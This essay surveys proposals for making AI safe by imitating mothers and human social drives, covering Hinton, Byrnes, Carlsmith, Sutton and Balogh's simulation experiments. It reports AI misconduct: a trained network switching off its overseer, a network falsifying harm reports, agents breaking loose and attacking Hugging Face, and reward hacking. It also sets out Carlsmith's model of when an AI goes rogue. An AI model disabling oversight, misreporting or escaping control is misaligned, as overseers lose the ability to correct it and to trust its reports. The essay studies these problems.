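A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get milk, warmth and attention by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. Human parents usually give children more authority as they grow up. A superintelligence with the same instinct might never hand over control to people, because they might never catch up with it.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong. In remarks that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reprinted, she called for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency" and said nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Her objection is serious, but it doesn't address Hinton's claim that people will be unable to keep control by other means.

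Overprotection is the most likely way for people to lose their say. A mother takes a knife from a toddler because she cares, and a superintelligence could see many adult decisions as just as reckless, including mountaineering, smoking and perhaps switching it off. More care would make this worse, so the machine would need a separate motive to respect people's choices. For the same reason, Byrnes doesn't want an AGI to have Sympathy Reward alone. LeCun's submission guardrail is meant to give people their say directly. But if Hinton is right that clever machines will get around such rules, people would keep their say only if the machine wanted them to have it.

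### Raising a network to care

In November 2026, Csaba Balogh, a data scientist at Semmelweis University in Budapest, published the first detailed attempt to build on Hinton's proposal. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In the experiments, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after people and then leaves.

The main setting is a tiny simulated world. At each step, there is a 50% chance that someone asks for water. The child must then serve them within two steps, but the water may be poisoned. The child can hand over the water, replace it, or work on its own task for reward. Serving clean water to the right person earns a thank-you reward of 3.

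One part of the child learns how acceptable each action is for the other person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Poisoning someone scores 0, missing a request scores 0.2, and causing no harm scores 1. The score accounts for later steps. For example, if the water is poisoned and two steps remain, working on its own task scores 0.2 because the child would no longer have time to replace the water and then serve it. Another part learns which actions earn the most reward. When the child acts, a veto removes every action that scores below 0.5. If all actions score below 0.5, the veto leaves only the least harmful ones.

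Balogh shows why a fixed penalty for harm would not be enough. With a penalty of 100, the child scores higher by neglecting a thirsty person once its own task is worth more than 103, which is the penalty plus the 3 it would get for the thank-you. The veto rules out forbidden actions however large the reward.

In the main test, the child trained with two people until its scores were accurate enough, and then the mother left. The child moved to a world with four people, and the reward for its own task rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the lowest level possible there. In another experiment, further training was meant to blur the network's distinction between harmful and harmless speech. Balogh's method accepted a change only if the network could still make every required judgement, and networks protected this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 short episodes.

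An earlier version that learned only from immediate harm failed its preregistered test. Two of the test's criteria were badly chosen, but one run in five also kept causing avoidable harm. When the child could switch its mother off during training, it often did so if its own task was worth 6 and the thank-you only 3. According to Balogh's formula, the thank-you would have had to be worth about 4.9 to prevent this.

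The child's behavior also depended on what it learned from. In one version, Balogh added an action that falsified reports of what had happened to people. A child that learned from those reports used the action constantly and caused 22 times the unavoidable harm while reporting none. It did not use the action to hide harm when it learned from people's actual condition instead.

The method resembles LeCun's guardrails more than Hinton's instinct. The child's reward never includes anyone's welfare, and the veto stops the child from acting on that reward when someone would suffer. Balogh leaves open whether a child that could remove the veto would choose to keep it. The experiments also don't test whether the method works when the child is more capable than its mother, which is the situation Hinton worries about.

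The guarantees hold only if people supply a correct list of harms and an accurate model of the world, and nobody tampers with the veto. The child sorts every possible action into 27 types. When Balogh allowed two people to be thirsty at once, those types no longer covered the situation, and the old scores permitted harmful actions. A language model would have to work out from ordinary conversation who needs help and what could hurt them, whereas the experiments supplied that information in advance.

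## The case for and against imitating living minds

Balogh's network looked after people because of a rule its designer wrote, and nothing in its reward resembled love. If such rules worked in the real world, builders would have little reason to copy a mother or any other living mind. So far the rules have worked only in tiny simulations, whereas some people do behave well in the real world.

### The argument from human examples

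Steven Byrnes wrote in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, and that this seems to prove that a plan based on human social instincts could work in principle. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Some people are reliably kind and honest.
2. Inborn drives and upbringing make them so.
3. The same drives and a similar upbringing would have the same effect in a machine.

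One objection to imitating human minds is that even kind and honest people might not be reliable in an AGI's position. A nurse who has been honest for 40 years has never been able to edit a patient's memory or think a thousand times faster than her supervisor. Nobody knows how well kindness lasts when power is that unequal. Byrnes replies that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well, and if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

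This inference from many people to one machine is too quick. Courts, elections and rivals restrain people who are not especially good, so a society might reach a good future even if no member could safely hold unchecked power. Builders who rely on the dilemma would have to copy some of those restraints as well as the drives.

There is fairly good evidence that drives and upbringing both matter. In a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. Upbringing matters most in extreme cases. Many children who had spent more than six months in Romania's severely neglectful orphanages still had social difficulties as young adults, even after growing up in adoptive families.

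In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that an AGI without social drives would learn to predict kindness without coming to want it, so raising it in a loving human family would not be enough to make it safe.

The usual human drives and an ordinary upbringing don't reliably produce good behavior. Most people have both, and plenty of them lie or bully. Unlike parents, an engineer could raise many machines from the same starting point, change one drive at a time and keep the version that turned out best. But she would still depend on tests that a machine with bad motives might learn to pass.

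Byrnes himself doubts that copied drives would automatically have the same effect in a machine, which would not live at human speed among equals. Another obstacle is practical, because a reward for someone else's happiness needs a signal that corresponds to happiness. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways to get one. Engineers could give the machine human-like emotions of its own and let it apply them to others. They could let it watch videos of people and then search its network for the concepts of emotion it had formed. Or they could write the concepts by hand, which Byrnes thinks is close to hopeless because a concept like embarrassment is useful only through its links to countless situations.

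Byrnes leans towards searching the network. A machine built that way might recognise embarrassment without ever having felt it, which would differ greatly from the human mechanism.

The best reply is that people know a lot about how human-like minds go wrong. Byrnes's main alternative is to give the AI a desire directly, such as to follow the law or invent a better solar cell, but he worries that its motivations would then be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. He would still be surprised if the best plan turned out to be copying biology. The human example is therefore a good reason to study how kindness develops, but a weaker reason to reproduce the circuit part by part.

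### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the best-known engineering argument against copying detail in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, while many researchers had been trying to give programs a grandmaster's understanding. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Built-in knowledge usually helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods improve as they use more of it.

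Byrnes's proposed circuit, with its face detectors, friend-or-enemy signal and bursts of arousal, looks like the kind of detail Sutton warned against. But his lesson doesn't rule out all borrowing from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as devices that are either on or off and showed that networks of them could calculate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) credits them with accidentally laying the foundation for AI. They left out almost everything else about neurons, and what they kept was easy to scale up.

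Sutton also wants machines to learn more like animals do. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that language models are a dead end because they can't learn on the job. He has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. This approach would imitate how animals learn without giving the agents animals' desires.

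In an Asterisk essay, Adam Marblestone argues in response that Sutton's bitter lesson leaves open what to train a machine for. More computing makes a chess program better at earning its reward. The program learns to win if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but learns to lose if a programmer swaps the signs, even with the same method and the same amount of computing.

Sutton's lesson might also apply to rewards. Developers already train networks to predict which answers people will prefer and use the predictions as rewards, so nobody has to write a rule for politeness. These predictions improve with more data and computing. But someone still has to decide whose preferences to collect, and a network that accurately predicts what people like to hear may reward false answers.

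### Ability without animal drives

The results of late 2026 are strong evidence that a machine can do original intellectual work without drives copied from living things. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One…* that mathematicians were still struggling to follow the proof later that month. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

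Similar models, trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, also do a growing share of AI research, although their developers did not build in hunger, a need for company or a circuit for sympathy.

These successes are much weaker evidence about safety. A proof checker can confirm a theorem regardless of the prover's goals, but no comparable program can check whether an adviser is trying to act in someone's interests.

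Some neuroscientists argue that copying the brain's structure would make AI safer. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, propose separating the networks that predict the world from those that choose actions, and sending the predictors a copy of each chosen action, as the brain does. They note that a language model can write that an avocado is soft but has never felt one give when pressed. They expect that giving models such experience would reduce false statements, and they attribute reward hacking to the lack of a grounded world model.

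Some of the listed failures, such as trouble with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, look dated given the results of 2026. The explanation of reward hacking is also doubtful, because the rats that pressed levers for brain stimulation had bodies and plenty of experience of food, yet the electrode still hijacked their reward systems. The proposed separation could still be useful if it let engineers inspect a machine's predictions and goals independently.

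### Will AGI be brain-like?

In the December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes repeats that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He has not changed his forecast from the previous year's edition, where he guessed that language models would become more impressive as tools but level off before reaching AGI, and would never be able to run the world without people. He expected someone to eventually work out the brain's algorithm or reinvent something like it. He conceded in that edition that language models had not levelled off yet.

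People learn from far less data than large language models do, which is good evidence that a better algorithm is possible. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train these models on more than ten trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because the child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things. But language models might still reach AGI, using far more data, before anyone finds the better algorithm.

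*My research agenda and work* presents the case for that other route, in which developers add continuous learning and better control of long tasks to language models until the resulting systems could take over. It acknowledges that Byrnes's scenario could happen first. The two routes could also meet, since language models that do AI research might discover the brain's algorithm.

Byrnes's forecast includes language models that are impressive tools, so a model proving famous theorems does not refute it. He would find it much harder to explain a language-model system that ran a company for years and mastered kinds of work that did not exist when its developers trained it.

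A narrower test would measure whether a model can work out an unfamiliar subject on the fly. Byrnes points out that no particular task tests this well, because a model may already know how to do it. Developers could remove a subject from the training data, but traces of it would probably remain. Testers might do better to invent a complicated system after training and track for months whether the model's skill kept growing as a person's would. If it did, there would be less reason to expect that AGI needs a different algorithm.

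Steady progress alone weakens his case more gradually. The year after his joke included the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which makes an imminent plateau less likely than it seemed in 2025. That would be a poor reason to stop preparing for brain-like AGI, because its safety problems would be different and few people work on them.

### What text passes on

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, contrasted animals with language models, which he called ghosts. Evolution prepares an animal's brain before birth, so a newborn zebra can soon run after its mother. Developers distil language models from text that people have written. Karpathy described pretraining, which gives a model a starting point without a body or a struggle to survive, as a poor substitute for evolution.

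If the text also passes on human motives, developers have already imitated living minds to some extent, without needing to understand the hypothalamus. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a case for this in a December 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*. He works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Pretraining gives a model human ideas, including goodness and badness, before any reward shapes its behaviour. The characters a model can adopt seem to reflect those ideas.

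Anthropic's cheating experiment fits this account. Giving the model permission to cheat removed most of its wider misbehaviour, as one would expect if it had learned an idea of what rule-breakers are like from human writing.

Text can also pass on less welcome patterns. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of OpenAI agents that broke loose that summer debated, put pressure on one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. This resembles human politics, but it doesn't show that any agent wanted to lead. Agents that work together need some way to settle disagreements, and human writing is full of examples of how to do so.

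Human writing expresses nearly every motive people have, from tenderness to cruelty, so later training has to favour some over others. It also has to make the favoured motives last. One agent objected to the attack on Hugging Face, but its objection did not last. Claude Opus 5.5 has no inborn drive to be honest, yet it never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. Training on text and rewards can evidently produce habits that withstand some pressure, but nobody has shown that these habits would last for years in a much more capable agent that kept learning.

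### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence with strange drives would get the world it most wanted, and that this world would be worthless to people. He thinks the drives may be less strange than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, partly because of pretraining. He adds that people who treat a chatbot's bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which chatbots behave well. But he finds it quite plausible that the drives will be strange, and asks whether that would be fatal.

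Carlsmith's answer depends on what the AI is for. He accepts that if an AI with enormous power pursued its own picture of the best long-term future, a small flaw in that picture could ruin everything. He concludes that people should not try to build such an AI, and should instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue.

An AI can refuse to do something because of the action itself rather than its outcome. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie now even to prevent herself from telling five lies later. In the same way, an AI could obey an instruction that leads to its own shutdown, even though it would then follow no more instructions. Carlsmith thinks such motives need not work as a person's do if they reliably produce refusals in the situations the AI actually meets. He compares this with image classifiers, many of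 which are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no person would make.

Carlsmith describes the choice to go rogue in terms of four quantities: how much the AI wants the power (ambition), how much it fears failing (failure aversion), how averse it is to the act itself (inhibition), and how content it is with the best acceptable option (satisfaction). A simple formula shows how they interact:

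score for going rogue = chance of success × gain − chance of failure × loss − inhibition

In this invented example, success is worth 10, failure costs 20, and the best acceptable option is worth 2.

| Situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Score for going rogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 50% | 3 | −8 | Obeys |
| Powerful AI | 99% | 3 | 6.7 | Goes rogue |
| Powerful AI with strong inhibition | 99% | 9 | 0.7 | Obeys |
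| The same AI finds a route its inhibition barely covers | 99% | 1 | 8.7 | Goes rogue |

Fear of failure, which restrains weak AIs, is almost useless against powerful ones, so Carlsmith also wants to limit the opportunities an AI has. He criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that takeover will involve almost no effort or risk, in which case any ambition would be enough to motivate it. He is mainly optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help make their successors safe.

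Carlsmith acknowledges that the table's last row is a serious problem for his approach. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and an AI that is good at this will be good at finding methods its inhibitions don't cover. Strange motives make the problem worse because they make it harder to predict what the inhibitions cover. Carlsmith calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives extremely dangerous, and wants people to move on quickly if they ever have to.

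Carlsmith also makes an exception for philosophy. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that it is important for AIs to reason about philosophical questions as humans do. One reason to agree is that new technology will force AIs to extend ideas such as consent to cases nobody has considered. If an AI extended them very differently from people, it could follow its instructions exactly and still do something people would hate.

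Byrnes and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to, because they expect different kinds of AI. Carlsmith's proposal needs an AI that already has a concept of following instructions and that developers can train to act on it, and language models come close to meeting those conditions. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI want a complicated goal described in words, so he looks to human-like drives such as pride and sympathy. Such drives may be unnecessary if language models lead to AGI, but builders may have few other starting points if Byrnes's forecast is right.

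### The dangers of imitation

Human social drives have faults that would be dangerous in a powerful machine. Byrnes would leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. Spite looks fairly easy to omit by preventing the friend-or-enemy signal from going below zero.

Status-seeking is harder to remove. In Byrnes's theory, it comes from the same wish for approval that makes people proud of being honest, so an engineer who removed the wish would probably lose both. There is also no level of rank that can satisfy everyone. If two machines each want to be the most admired adviser, at least one will be disappointed, and each has a reason to undermine the other. Byrnes suggests choosing whom the AGI admires, using programs that recognise particular people on video, but two machines that admired the same person would still be rivals.

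A machine with a copied need for company might also suffer when alone, if machines can suffer at all. Byrnes thinks human-like drives would be the better choice if AGIs are conscious or eventually succeed humanity, though he isn't sure.

Brain research meant to make AGI safe could also speed up its arrival. Publishing how the cortex learns could leave less time to prepare, and Byrnes already expects that time to be short. He also expects brain-like AGI to need far less computing power than most people imagine, so governments would struggle to track who was training it.

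Secrecy also has a drawback. Byrnes imagines programmers who discover late in their work that the obvious reward functions produce a dangerous machine. They search the literature for a better one, which they will find only if someone has published it. He has therefore concentrated on the reward function. A researcher who shares his view of the brain could reasonably publish work on drives while being more careful about publishing work on the cortex's learning algorithm.

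That division is safe only if drives contribute little to ability, which Marblestone disputes. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he attributes the brain's advantage to its reward functions rather than its architecture, and treats how genes encode rewards as part of the question of how the brain learns so much from so little. If he is right, a map of the hypothalamus that helped one team build a kinder machine could also help other teams build more capable ones.
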